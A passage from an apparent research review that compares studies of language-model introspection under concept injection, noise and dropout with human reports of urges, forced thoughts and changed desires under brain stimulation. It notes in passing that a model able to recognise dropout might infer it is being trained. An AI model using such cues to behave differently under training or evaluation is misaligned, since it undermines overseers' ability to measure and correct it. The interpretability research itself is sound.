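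*Latent Introspection*, by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, complicates this picture. They removed the vector before asking the question, and Qwen-32B could still often pick the injected concept from a numbered list. Its activations near the last layer indicated the right number in 99.9% of cases for "programming" and 89% for "death", though never for "cats" or "bread". The list was shuffled, so a simple tendency to say "death" would not produce the right digit. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the concept may persist in the model without it recognising that someone injected the concept, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

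Detection of injected concepts is probably not unique to Claude, but it is clearly fragile. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials and tentatively attributes Lindsey's result to Anthropic's particular post-training. But that test used only two concepts and a numerically compressed copy of the model, while Lederman and Mahowald got successes from the same model with hundreds of concepts. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* reports a 20% success rate in Llama 3.1 8B, a model about one fiftieth the size.

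### Saying yes for the wrong reasons

Lindsey's control questions, such as whether most spiders have six legs, rule out a tendency to say yes to everything. Lederman and Mahowald looked for a narrower tendency by keeping the form of the injection prompt and changing what it asked about.

In one version, the researcher claimed to give the model hands it could feel on half of the trials. Under injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen reported feeling hands 29% of the time. In a second version, it was asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, and it said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers. In a third, the injected model was asked whether somebody had injected a thought into a *different* model. It had no evidence about this, yet at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself.

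So part of the yes rate comes from the form of the prompt. But at the layers Lederman and Mahowald consider most reliable, claims about the model's own injected thoughts were still more common than any of these false claims.

The researchers first took the gap between the model's answers about itself and its answers about another model as a sign of direct access, but they have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, it also said yes less often at early layers. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, it made many more false claims than it had with the long prompt, though often still fewer than when asked about itself in a short prompt.

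Macar and colleagues tested the yes-bias explanation, in which some concept vectors happen to point along a direction that promotes "yes". Reversing such a vector should then promote "no". They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions, for example trees minus bread and then bread minus trees. In 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, the model detected both injections, which a single "yes" direction can't explain. Such a direction may still contribute, because the direction that best separates detected from undetected concepts accounted for a substantial part of the variation in detection.

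A different explanation is that injection makes the model less sure of everything. Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, measured the gap between the scores that 14 open models give "yes" and "no", which determines the odds of each answer. Injection tended to shrink this gap toward zero, whichever answer the model had favoured.

The usual controls could miss this. Suppose, for example, that injection halves every gap. On a question like "Is the Earth flat?", the gap might go from −10 to −5, leaving the probability of a "yes" under 1%. On the injection question, it might go from −2 to −1, raising the probability from 12% to 27%. The model would appear to detect something, even though injection had changed the gap more on the Earth question. Averaged over the 14 models, the shift toward "yes" was no larger for the injection question than for factual questions, but individual models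 differed widely in both directions.

On this account, the model then gets the concept's name from the vector, which is still active while the model writes its answer. Sridharan also asked models whether they detected a thought about oceans while injecting an unrelated concept, such as masquerades. The models said yes about as often as when the injected concept was oceans.

The result with mismatched concepts is evidence against the view that these models read the content of an injection, and Lederman and Mahowald's account predicts it. Shrinking a gap to zero can't make "yes" more likely than "no", so it can't by itself explain why Gemma detects "trees" 97% of the time. One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* replied to Sridharan that leaving the vector on during the answer adds noise and makes it impossible to tell naming from leakage. The experiments in *Latent Introspection*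 avoid both problems by switching the vector off before the model answers.

### Asking where instead of whether

A model's "yes" to a yes/no question could always come from a general push toward saying "yes". To avoid this problem, Victor Godet proposed, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. A general push toward "yes" doesn't favour any particular sentence.

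Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, built a strict version of this test. They either injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens or did nothing, and the model had to give the label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not learn from its own writing. On average, three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families chose the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of injection trials, where guessing would score 10%. Llama also named a position in 37% of trials without an injection, and the other two did so in about 11%. The researchers selected the concepts that were easiest to locate, so a random selection would probably give lower scores.

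The researchers then traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a layer that select which earlier tokens to draw on. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. The researchers gave the first set its values from an injection at one position and the later heads their values from an injection at another. The model named the later heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first set's position in 3% to 5%.

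Zou and colleagues call the first set "gate heads", whereas the gates that Macar and colleagues found are MLP features. The two studies also used different tasks. In both, one mechanism governs whether the model reports anything and another governs the details.

Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that models locate well with concepts they locate badly. The well-located concepts caused only slightly larger changes in the gate heads, by 4% to 22%. The difference in how well those changes lined up with the heads' existing settings was bigger, at 13% to 285%. A model may therefore miss a large change if it lines up poorly with those settings.

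Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give a reason not to read too much into success at this task. They altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences, then trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model would answer. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of base training, the model's accuracy had reached 89.6%. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, where chance was 11%. The alteration leaves an easily readable trace in any network of this design, so a model can learn to report it without being able to inspect much else about itself.

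A remaining objection is that all of this is only anomaly detection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. This is a fair reply about the meaning of "introspection", but it doesn't settle whether the same mechanism would respond to an ordinary want.

### Noise and dropout

If models respond to disturbance and not to meaning, they should notice changes that have no meaning. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tests two such changes, neither of which contains a concept that could leak into the answer. Dropout sets a random fraction of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, and Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each activation.

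The researchers showed eight open models two sentences, disturbed the processing of one, and asked which it was. At sufficient strength, all eight were right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. When asked about something else, such as which sentence mentioned animals, they were still right at least 95% of the time over the range of strengths used in the later tests, so they were not simply choosing the disturbed sentence. When given a single sentence and a yes/no question, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time without a disturbance. At the highest strengths in that range, most answered yes at least 66% of the time when the disturbance was dropout and at least 95.9% when it was noise.

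This seems to conflict with other results. Opus 4.1 had difficulty noticing Lindsey's random vectors, random noise had almost no effect in *Latent Introspection*, and the models in Zou and colleagues' study could not locate random directions at all. The amount of disturbance may explain the difference. Fornasiere and colleagues altered every layer across a whole sentence, whereas Zou and colleagues altered one token at one layer. Rubin and colleagues also altered whole sentences, with vectors four times as long as a typical activation. Half of those vectors were random, and the model located 89.6% of all the vectors, so it must have located at least 79% of the random ones. Models probably notice meaningful vectors with less disturbance because they already have features that respond to them.

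In the study, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B could locate a disturbance better than chance, before any post-training. Fornasiere and colleagues found that DPO made the model more reluctant to say yes when it was uncertain, but no less sensitive. This suggests that models learn to detect disturbances during their initial training, and that DPO mainly affects when they report one. That fits the drop in false positives that Macar and colleagues saw after DPO, but it doesn't explain why their base model's yes/no answers didn't distinguish trials with an injected concept from trials without one.

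Two of the eight models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, had some ability to tell dropout from noise without examples, and did better as the disturbance got stronger. They could also do this when the researchers called the options "masking" and "jitter", but not with any of 50 pairs of unrelated labels such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". So at least these two models detect something about the kind of disturbance as well as its presence. Developers sometimes use dropout in training and normally switch it off afterwards, so Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model able to recognise it might work out that it is being trained, even if nothing in the text indicates this.

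## Urges and thoughts evoked by stimulating the cortex

A language model may detect an injection simply because it disturbs the model's normal processing. Patients are much less sensitive to disturbance alone. At most places on the cortex, they feel nothing when a mapping current is applied.

### How often current produces a report

In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020) compiled ten years of mapping sessions at Stanford, covering 1,537 sites in 67 patients with epilepsy. After each burst of current, patients said whether they had noticed any change in their body or experience. If they hadn't, the neurologist raised the current in steps until something happened or the current reached the safe limit.

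The team counted a site as responsive if stimulating it had any effect, including a visible movement. Only 573 sites, or 37.3%, were responsive. Effects first appeared at an average of 4.68 milliamperes, while the other sites showed no effect up to an average of 6.54 milliamperes, so weak current probably doesn't explain most of the unresponsive sites.

The rate depended on which brain network a site belonged to. It was 55% in the network for movement and bodily sensation, 52% in the visual network, and 50% in the salience network, which responds to things that matter to a person. It fell to 32% in the frontoparietal network, which helps control attention, and to 21% in the default network, which is active in memory and mind-wandering and covers a large part of the frontal lobe. Fox notes in *How intracranial brain stimulation affects conscious experience* that the effects that current does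 have in these higher networks tend to be complex and hard to predict. Elaborate experiences are therefore rare, and the published quotations come from a few patients out of many.

Patients sometimes report an effect when no current is delivered. Fox and colleagues ran 116 sham trials, and patients reported an effect in 11 of them (9.5%). One patient gave five of these false reports and six others gave one each. Fox and Parvizi examined 159 sham trials in 44 patients and also found 11 false reports (6.9%), although three quarters of the patients never gave one. In those trials, the experimenter adjusted the stimulator, pressed the usual buttons and asked the usual questions, so the patient could judge only by sensation. Both rates are far higher than Lyu and colleagues found, perhaps because the studies had different rules for what counts as a report. A rate near 10% would matter most in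 the default network, where real current produced reports at only one site in five and each site could be tested several times.

### Urges in the supplementary motor area

The supplementary motor area (SMA) lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, just in front of the cortex that controls the foot. Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, mapped this surface in 13 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in place for several days. The patients named pictures on flash cards while the team applied bursts of current lasting up to five seconds. The team raised the current by 0.5 or 1 milliampere at a time, to a maximum of 10 milliamperes, and usually stopped at the first visible response.

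Stimulation produced a response at 129 of 299 sites, most often a movement. At 15 sites in four patients, the patients felt an urge to move or felt that a movement was about to happen. About half of those sites were in one patient, whose electrode contacts were only half a centimetre apart. At one site, a current of 4 milliamperes gave this patient a "need to do something with right hand". At 5 milliamperes, the hand turned over and the arm extended as if to push something away.

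The stronger current did not always produce the movement the patient had felt an urge to make. At a neighbouring site, the patient felt an "urge to move right leg inward" at 4 milliamperes, but 5 milliamperes rotated the right shoulder. At another site, the patient reported urges to move the arm throughout the range from 4 to 10 milliamperes, but the arm only bent slightly at the elbow.

Later summaries often describe a closer match between urge and movement. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, for example, says that stronger current at the same point contracts the corresponding muscles, and presents this as evidence that the urge accompanies real preparation to act. The mismatches don't refute that idea, since a stronger current may reach more tissue and have a different effect, but they show that the urge did not reliably predict what the patient's body would do next.

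Fried and colleagues describe no sham trials that would rule out suggestion as the cause of some of the urges, but the layout of the sites makes this unlikely. A patient who was only trying to be helpful would have no reason to name the body part that fits the site. Across all 129 responsive sites, those farther forward tended to affect body parts nearer the face (a rank correlation of 0.74). The urges in the best-documented patient followed the same order, with the leg urge next to sites that moved the leg and the arm urges farther forward.

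Such urges may also be easy to miss. *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex* (Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 452 stimulations in 38 patients and found only two that produced an urge without a movement. Fried and colleagues suggest that earlier surgeons had not described these urges because they often appear only at currents just below the level that moves a limb, and because patients may not think to mention a feeling when everyone is watching for movement.

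The patients knew they had electrodes in their brains, but Fried and colleagues don't mention asking anyone where an urge came from. The patients' recorded words are about what they felt like doing.

### Wanting to move, then believing it happened

Stimulating the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, can produce a wish to move, but it never produced movement in the patients studied. This is evidence that an urge to move is not just the first stage of a movement.

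In *Movement Intention after Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported on seven patients whose brains they stimulated during awake surgery. According to the British Psychological Society, three of them felt a powerful desire to move when the current reached the parietal cortex. Stimulating the right side made patients want to move the left hand, arm or foot, while stimulating the left side made them want to move their lips or talk.

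In one exchange reported in Discover's *Found a Part of the Brain That Makes You Want to Move*, a researcher asked a 76-year-old man whether he had moved after a weak pulse. "No," he answered. "I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." Another patient said, "It felt like I wanted to move my foot," according to Scientific American's *The Will to Power*, and added, "Not sure how to explain." Koch, who wrote that article, notes that the feeling arose without prompting and did not occur during sham stimulation. These wishes therefore fit the definition of an induced motive more clearly than Fried's urges do.

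With stronger current, the patients became convinced that they had moved. One who had earlier wanted to lick his lips said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" Sensors on the muscles recorded no activity. Desmurget proposes that the parietal cortex simulates how an intended movement should unfold, and that the brain normally checks this simulation against feedback from the body. A strong current might start the simulation without any actual movement.

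If that is right, these patients accurately reported a misleading state. Their brains were in the state that normally accompanies movement, and they reported what that state is like. An observer who knew only what their muscles had done would call the report mistaken.

Three patients is a small sample, and one of them may be atypical. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that a tumour lay close to one patient's stimulation site and may have led the surrounding cortex to reorganise. The paper's own experiment, which used magnetic pulses through the skull, produced a sensation of movement from two motor areas but not from a parietal site. This is weak evidence against Desmurget, because most of his sites were farther to the side, his bursts lasted four seconds instead of half a second, and a sensation of movement is different from an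 intention to move.

Popular accounts often contrast urges from the SMA with those from the parietal cortex. Discover's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* describes the SMA urges as strong, irrepressible and somehow beyond the patient's own will, and the parietal urges as feeling like the patient's own intentions. The description of the parietal urges has some support, since Desmurget's patients spontaneously used words such as "will", "desire" and "wanting to". Fried's paper offers little support for the description of the SMA urges. One patient reported a "strong urge to raise right elbow", but Fried and colleagues don't describe anyone who felt overpowered or called the urge foreign.

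### Movements that patients deny or disown

Desmurget and colleagues found the reverse pattern in the premotor cortex, which lies in front of the main motor strip. Stimulation there moved patients' mouths or the limbs on the opposite side of the body, yet the patients firmly denied that they had moved.

A patient who says "I didn't move" may not have noticed his arm move, or he may have noticed but not regarded the movement as his own action. Desmurget and colleagues interpret the denial as a lack of awareness. They are probably right, because a patient who had noticed the movement would be more likely to mention it and then say he hadn't done it.

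In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), written near the end of his life, Wilder Penfield recalled that when he made a conscious patient's hand move by stimulating the motor cortex with an electrode, he often asked the patient about it. By his account, patients invariably answered, "I didn't do that. You did." When the current made them vocalise, they told him that he had pulled the sound out of them.

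Penfield was recalling decades of operations and gave no count of patients or trials, so "invariably" should probably not be taken as a measured rate. A sham trial would add little, because the question arose only after a hand had visibly moved. It is unclear from his recollection how the patients knew that he had caused the movement. They were awake while a surgeon touched their brains with an electrode, so they could easily have inferred that he caused a movement they hadn't intended, whether or not it felt foreign.

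Penfield and Desmurget also asked different questions. Desmurget asked "Did you move?", which leaves open whether a movement took place. Penfield asked about a movement that had already happened, which invites the patient to say who caused it. One of Desmurget's patients wanted to roll his tongue but had no movement to explain, so the question gave him no reason to mention the surgeon.

### A determination to push on

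The urges described so far each concern a single movement, but Parvizi and colleagues produced a state closer to a mood or an attitude by stimulating the anterior midcingulate cortex. They describe it as the expectation of an imminent challenge, together with a determination to overcome it. Patients did not feel this determination in sham trials, when they believed the current was on, so knowing about the procedure was not enough to produce it.

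The team asked the patients to describe their emotions. When a researcher asked one patient whether the feeling was positive or negative, he said it was "more of a positive thing like: push harder" and repeated the last two words several times, according to *Josef Parvizi Discovers the "Will to Persevere" in the Brain*, an article from the Iranian American organisation PAAIA. These questions were about what the patients felt, so his answer does not show whether he took the determination to be his own. "Push harder" could be how a person expresses his own resolve, or what someone else would say to urge him on.

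The current sped up the patient's heartbeat and produced a feeling of warmth and sensations in his chest and neck. It might have produced only bodily arousal, and the patient, who was in hospital preparing for brain surgery, might have supplied the motive himself by interpreting that arousal as getting ready for a struggle. In a frightening place, the same arousal might have felt like fear.

The control trials can't exclude this, because stimulating nearby sites did not produce the bodily arousal either. A better control would be to stimulate a site that raises the heart rate by the same amount without producing any determination. In *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex* (2026), bodily sensations such as numbness, shocks, heat and cold were the most frequent response to stimulating the cingulate cortex, with 99 occurrences. However, both of Parvizi's patients described the same unusual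 mixture of worry and motivation, which a racing heart alone would not necessarily produce.

Two researchers outside the team thought the patients' words matched their own theories. William Seeley, a neurologist who studies the salience network, said in *Inside the Brain's Salience Network, the Will to Press On* (Quanta Magazine, 2013) that the patients' language resonated with his view that the network detects and responds to important challenges. Another researcher, quoted by National Geographic, thought the region decides how much effort an action is worth. He matched the patients' foreboding to the downside of making an effort and their determination to the commitment to make it. But he warned that these similarities deserve as much caution as the findings themselves. The same few sentences from patients fit both theories, so they don't strongly support either one.

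### Forced thoughts

Urges and resolve are the human cases closest to an induced motive, while an involuntary thought is the closest to an injected concept. Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper called such thoughts "forced thinking" when they occurred as a rare symptom of frontal lobe seizures.

*Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography* (Popa, Donos and colleagues, 2016) reports that stimulation produced forced thoughts in three of 52 patients at a hospital in Bucharest. The team applied current in five-second bursts, gradually raising it from 0.1 to 3 milliamperes. The patients knew they were being stimulated and had been told to report any psychological or physical change during or after each trial. They were often doing a task at the time, such as counting or listing words of a certain kind.

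The first patient, a 35-year-old woman, had electrodes in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in working memory and control of behaviour. At 1.25 milliamperes, she reported that the stimulation replaced the word in her mind with something else, but she couldn't remember what. At 3 milliamperes, while she was listing words, it happened again, and she said "the idea of leaving" had replaced the word. Her head and eyes also turned to the right.

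For the second patient, a 28-year-old man, the current went into the white matter under the left prefrontal cortex, where nerve fibres connect brain regions. A current of just 0.25 milliamperes gave him a thought that seemed "to come from nowhere". In a later trial at 3 milliamperes, he had a thought that he couldn't remember but said might be embarrassing if spoken aloud. The third patient, a 29-year-old man, had the electrode on the right side. At 1.25 milliamperes he stopped listing words. "I feel like someone erases all my thoughts," he said, adding that something else had taken their place and captured all his attention.

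All three patients noticed that something had happened, but only one of them, on one occasion, said what the thought was. Large open models also detect injected concepts more often than they identify them. But when Qwen detected a concept it could not name, it usually guessed "apple", whereas two of these patients said that they couldn't remember. That counts in the patients' favour, but it is hard to know how much, because nobody could check their answers, and Popa and colleagues could not have told whether the woman had made up "the idea of leaving".

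Popa and colleagues also describe no sham trials. The current may merely have interrupted the task, and a person who loses a word halfway through a list might conclude that another thought had pushed it out. This could explain the first and third patients' reports fairly well, but it less easily explains the thought that seemed to come from nowhere at 0.25 milliamperes. Popa and colleagues note that other contacts did not have this effect at the same low currents, which makes it less likely that the patients were reporting what they thought the team wanted to hear.

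*Forced Conceptual Thought Induced by Electrical Stimulation of the Left Prefrontal Gyrus* (Liu, Friedman and colleagues, 2020) describes three more patients who had intrusive thoughts during stimulation of the left lateral prefrontal cortex. Forced thoughts have therefore been reported at more than one hospital, but these reports cover only six patients.

Popa and colleagues infer that an evoked thought involves different circuits from a natural one. If so, a person might have some basis for telling the two apart. In the second patient, they traced which regions responded to single pulses at the site and found activity across much of the frontal lobe and in the insula. But this is weak evidence, because they did not record the same patient having a natural intrusive thought for comparison.

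The idea of leaving also shows that a thought can be close to a motive, in this case a wish to leave, without being one. Popa and colleagues saw no attempt to act on any of the thoughts and describe them as free of emotion.

### Site and question

These studies don't show why some patients say "I felt a desire to" and others say "you did that". The teams that evoked wishes stimulated the SMA or the parietal cortex, and their patients described what they wanted to do. Penfield stimulated the motor cortex and asked about a movement. Either the site or the question could explain the difference in the answers, and none of these studies tested the two separately.

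The forced thoughts suggest that the stimulation site, or the kind of state it produces, affects whether patients describe an origin, apart from what they are asked. Popa and colleagues asked only about changes, as Fox and colleagues did, but Popa's patients volunteered an origin. The first blamed the stimulation, the second said the thought came from nowhere, and the third spoke of "someone". The patients who wanted to move a foot or lick their lips did not mention an origin. Patients may feel more need to explain a thought that interrupts a task than a mild wish to move.

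The wording of the question must matter too, because a patient who says "I had a desire" reveals little about whether he considers the desire his own. People use the same words for a wish they endorse and for a craving they don't want. Desmurget's patients also knew that a surgeon was stimulating their brains. One of them could have felt a desire to roll his tongue, reported it in those words, and then answered "from you" if asked where it came from. Reporting a desire would then be compatible with attributing it to the surgeon.

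Patients may regard a movement as their own even when electrical stimulation caused it. The physiologist José Delgado described a patient who gave ordinary reasons for making movements that the current had produced.

To separate the two influences, a team would have to stimulate motor and parietal sites in the same patient, mix in sham trials, and ask the same questions every time about what the patient felt and where it came from.

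## Wants and moods under deep brain stimulation

A deep brain stimulator runs continuously, so the patient has no two-second burst to report on. A doctor adjusts it by changing the voltage or choosing which of the metal contacts on each electrode carry current. Finding good settings can take months. According to *Update on Neuromodulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, the usual settings affect a fairly large volume of tissue and change activity far beyond the target.

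DBS can change how someone spends the next few years, a much larger effect than the brief wish to move a foot that cortical stimulation may produce. For *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people in Amsterdam who had DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts and rituals can fill most of the day. One man arranged to go to university, twenty years after OCD had kept him from it. A woman who had disliked walks joined a walking club.

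These patients were also recovering from a severe illness, and most people who recover start to want things again. The study had no control group, and de Haan and colleagues point out that any treatment that reduced anxiety as much would probably bring some of the same changes. The definition of an induced motive requires comparing what the patient wants with the current on and with it off, and few of these cases include that comparison.

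### A taste for Johnny Cash

One case includes such a comparison, though by accident. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch man, called Mr. B., who had suffered from OCD for 46 years. In December 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that helps process reward. His anxiety eased within six weeks. Over six months, with behavioural therapy added, his score on the standard OCD scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident and started to call himself "Mr. B. II".

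Music had never been very important to the patient. For decades he had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years, without tiring of it. But when his stimulators ran down or were accidentally turned off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

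These interruptions are stronger evidence because nobody planned them. If Mr. B. didn't know that the battery was flat, his expectations can't explain why he went back to the Rolling Stones. However, Mantione and colleagues don't say how many interruptions there were, or whether he had already noticed other signs that the current was off, which may well have included his anxiety. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) interviewed the same man, under the name Adrian, for *Becoming more oneself* and report that his compulsions returned immediately when his doctors tried other settings. An anxious person might prefer familiar music, in which case the current affected his taste only through his mood.

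Mantione and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that the music suited Mr. B.'s new confidence. When he listened to Johnny Cash, he walked up and down the room and felt like the hero of a film. "It seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS," he told them. They also consider whether the music was a new obsession, but he enjoyed it, felt no anxiety before listening and was not uncomfortable when he couldn't listen.

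The current probably changed how rewarding Mr. B. found music, or a certain kind of rhythm and voice, but whichever explanation is right, it carried no information about Johnny Cash. He happened to hear Cash on the radio, and might have become a fan of someone else if another song had been playing.

Other reports of changed wants after accumbens stimulation are harder to interpret. *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a woman with severe OCD who quit smoking and lost a lot of weight, but leaves open whether stimulation directly caused these changes. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012) tested a 38-year-old man with the stimulator on and off. He made more careful choices in a gambling task when it was on. Testing him in both conditions allowed a proper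 comparison, but he was the only patient in the study.

### Choosing the current

Because doctors can adjust DBS, patients can want changes to the stimulation itself. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik and colleagues describe a man treated with accumbens stimulation for OCD and anxiety. His doctor tried a series of voltages, and the man rated himself happier as they rose, until the feeling became too much. They settled on a moderate setting. The next day he felt fine but asked the doctor to raise the voltage slightly so he could be a little happier in the coming weeks, and the doctor refused.

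The man may have asked for more stimulation because, like most people, he wanted to be a little happier and had just learned that it was possible. But the stimulator was already on when he asked, so the current may also have contributed to his wish for more. Only asking him again with the stimulator off could have helped separate these explanations.

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a Dutch paper by Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. With his stimulator on, he could move reasonably well but was manic. He ran up large debts, and his doctors judged him unable to make decisions about his treatment. With the stimulator off, the mania disappeared, but he could not get out of bed. The doctors considered him competent in that state and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have the stimulator on, although it meant living in a psychiatric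 hospital.

The man therefore decided, while his stimulator was off, to live with wants he would have only because of the stimulation. His doctors had good reason to rely on this decision, since he was not manic when he made it. But he was also severely disabled at the time, which must have influenced his choice.

A few patients have controlled the current themselves. In 1972, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, reported on a young man who pressed a button to stimulate his own septal region, near the accumbens, up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session. The man protested when the team took the device away. He was gay, and Heath was trying to make him heterosexual and hired a prostitute as part of the experiment. The work deserves condemnation on ethical grounds alone. The evidence is also weaker because the man was a psychiatric patient who depended on Heath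 for treatment, so he was not in a good position to contradict him.

Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman with chronic pain whose thalamic electrode also produced erotic sensations. She knew the electrode caused the sensations but still wanted them. She stimulated herself throughout the day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

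### Mania, gambling and dopamine drugs

Leentjens's patient developed mania, a recognised complication of stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, which is a frequent target in Parkinson's disease. The systematic review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* lists mania, hypomania (a milder form of mania) and hypersexuality among the most common psychiatric disorders after such stimulation.

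There is fairly good evidence that the current itself can cause hypomania, because the effect depends on which contact is active. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on 22 patients with Parkinson's disease whose mood rose when doctors activated a particular contact during the first programming of the device. The study included only patients who had this reaction, so it doesn't show how common the reaction is. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* links hypomania to contacts in the lower part of the nucleus, where brief stimulation also made patients more willing to take risks.

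In de Haan and colleagues' OCD group, 7 of the 18 participants had hypomanic phases after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. The phases lasted about two days. Most of the seven enjoyed them and wished they would last longer, although two thought their energy and high spirits were a bit too much.

The causes of gambling and hypersexuality are harder to determine because of the drugs patients take for Parkinson's disease. Dopamine agonists, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine, can themselves lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sex. In *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (2017) cite an estimate that almost 17% of Parkinson's patients who take these drugs develop such a problem. Doctors often reduce the dose after DBS surgery, so compulsive behaviour might decline even if the current had no effect on it or made it slightly worse.

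In their review, *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease*, Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020) conclude that diagnosed impulse-control disorders usually become less common after surgery. But outcomes vary a lot between patients. In *Predictors of short-term impulsive and compulsive behaviour after subthalamic stimulation*, a study of 55 patients, impulsive and compulsive behaviour had clearly worsened in 27.3% after six months and clearly improved in 29.1%.

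To separate the effects of stimulation from those of drugs, researchers can test the same patients with the stimulator on and off. Scherrer and colleagues describe the results of these tests as more mixed than those of before-and-after comparisons. So a patient who starts gambling after surgery may be responding to the current, a drug or both, and researchers can't yet reliably tell which. The patient probably can't tell from what the urge feels like either.

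### More oneself, or less

Case reports tend to describe unusual patients, so interviewing whole groups helps correct for this. For their 2017 paper, de Haan and colleagues asked the same 18 people with OCD whether they had changed as a person. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt they had not changed, and one felt she had become less herself.

The question was ambiguous. Some participants said they had changed completely, because they were finally the person they would have been without OCD. Others gave the same reason for saying they hadn't changed at all. De Haan and colleagues counted both groups as having become more themselves. They suggest that the first group was thinking of how they now behaved, while the second was thinking of their values and opinions, which had mostly stayed the same.

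Many participants spoke their minds more after DBS. Nine felt this reflected who they were, while three felt it didn't suit them. One woman, whom the paper calls Janet, had lost friends because of her new directness and cared less about other people. She didn't like these changes and wondered whether they were really her. But in the end she thought she was more like her present self, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others.

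Sexual desire also increased in five of the 18 patients. Three thought they had regained a natural desire that OCD had suppressed. The other two found the increase alien, and one of them said it was as if someone standing next to her had the desire. Stimulating the same part of the brain can therefore produce a desire that some patients regard as their own and others do not.

The share of patients who feel more themselves could easily differ in another group. De Haan and colleagues chose participants to cover a wide range of experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who were good at describing theirs. All the participants had also been offered behavioural therapy as part of the treatment, and one man partly credited the therapy with returning him to the boy he had been before secondary school.

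Gilbert and colleagues found more estrangement among 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease. Eight had felt estranged from themselves at times since the operation, four had not, and five gave answers too unclear to classify. A 52-year-old woman, Patient 04, was the worst affected. She became manic and attempted suicide, and she wished she could pull the implant out. Her children told her they no longer recognised her, because she was so impulsive and kept changing her mind.

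Others felt estranged because they felt so well. Patient 09 felt fifteen years younger and so strong that she tried to move a pool table. She ruptured a disc and spent two months in a wheelchair. She blamed DBS for her confidence but accepted that the accident was her own fault.

Gilbert and colleagues conclude that patients who felt more alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged afterwards. The four patients without estrangement had all said that Parkinson's disease did not intrude on their lives, while the eight with estrangement had all found it devastating. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Even if earlier alienation and later estrangement were unrelated, all four of those patients would fall among the nine without clear estrangement about one time in nineteen. The patients were also recalling their earlier feelings one to six years after the operation, so their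 experience with DBS may have affected their memories.

Other patients with Parkinson's disease say they simply feel like themselves again. One of ten people interviewed for *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* said, "I know I'm back to me again." In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a patient cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted he was a person.

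Patients with DBS for depression or OCD expressed the most doubt about individual feelings. Eran Klein, Sara Goering and colleagues (2016) spoke to 15 people with implants about a future device that would adjust itself. According to the summary in *Using brain-computer interfaces*, some participants expected such a device to help them express themselves, while others feared it would distort their sense of self. Some were already unsure with their current devices. One wondered how much of their thinking was still their own, and how they would deal with things without stimulation.

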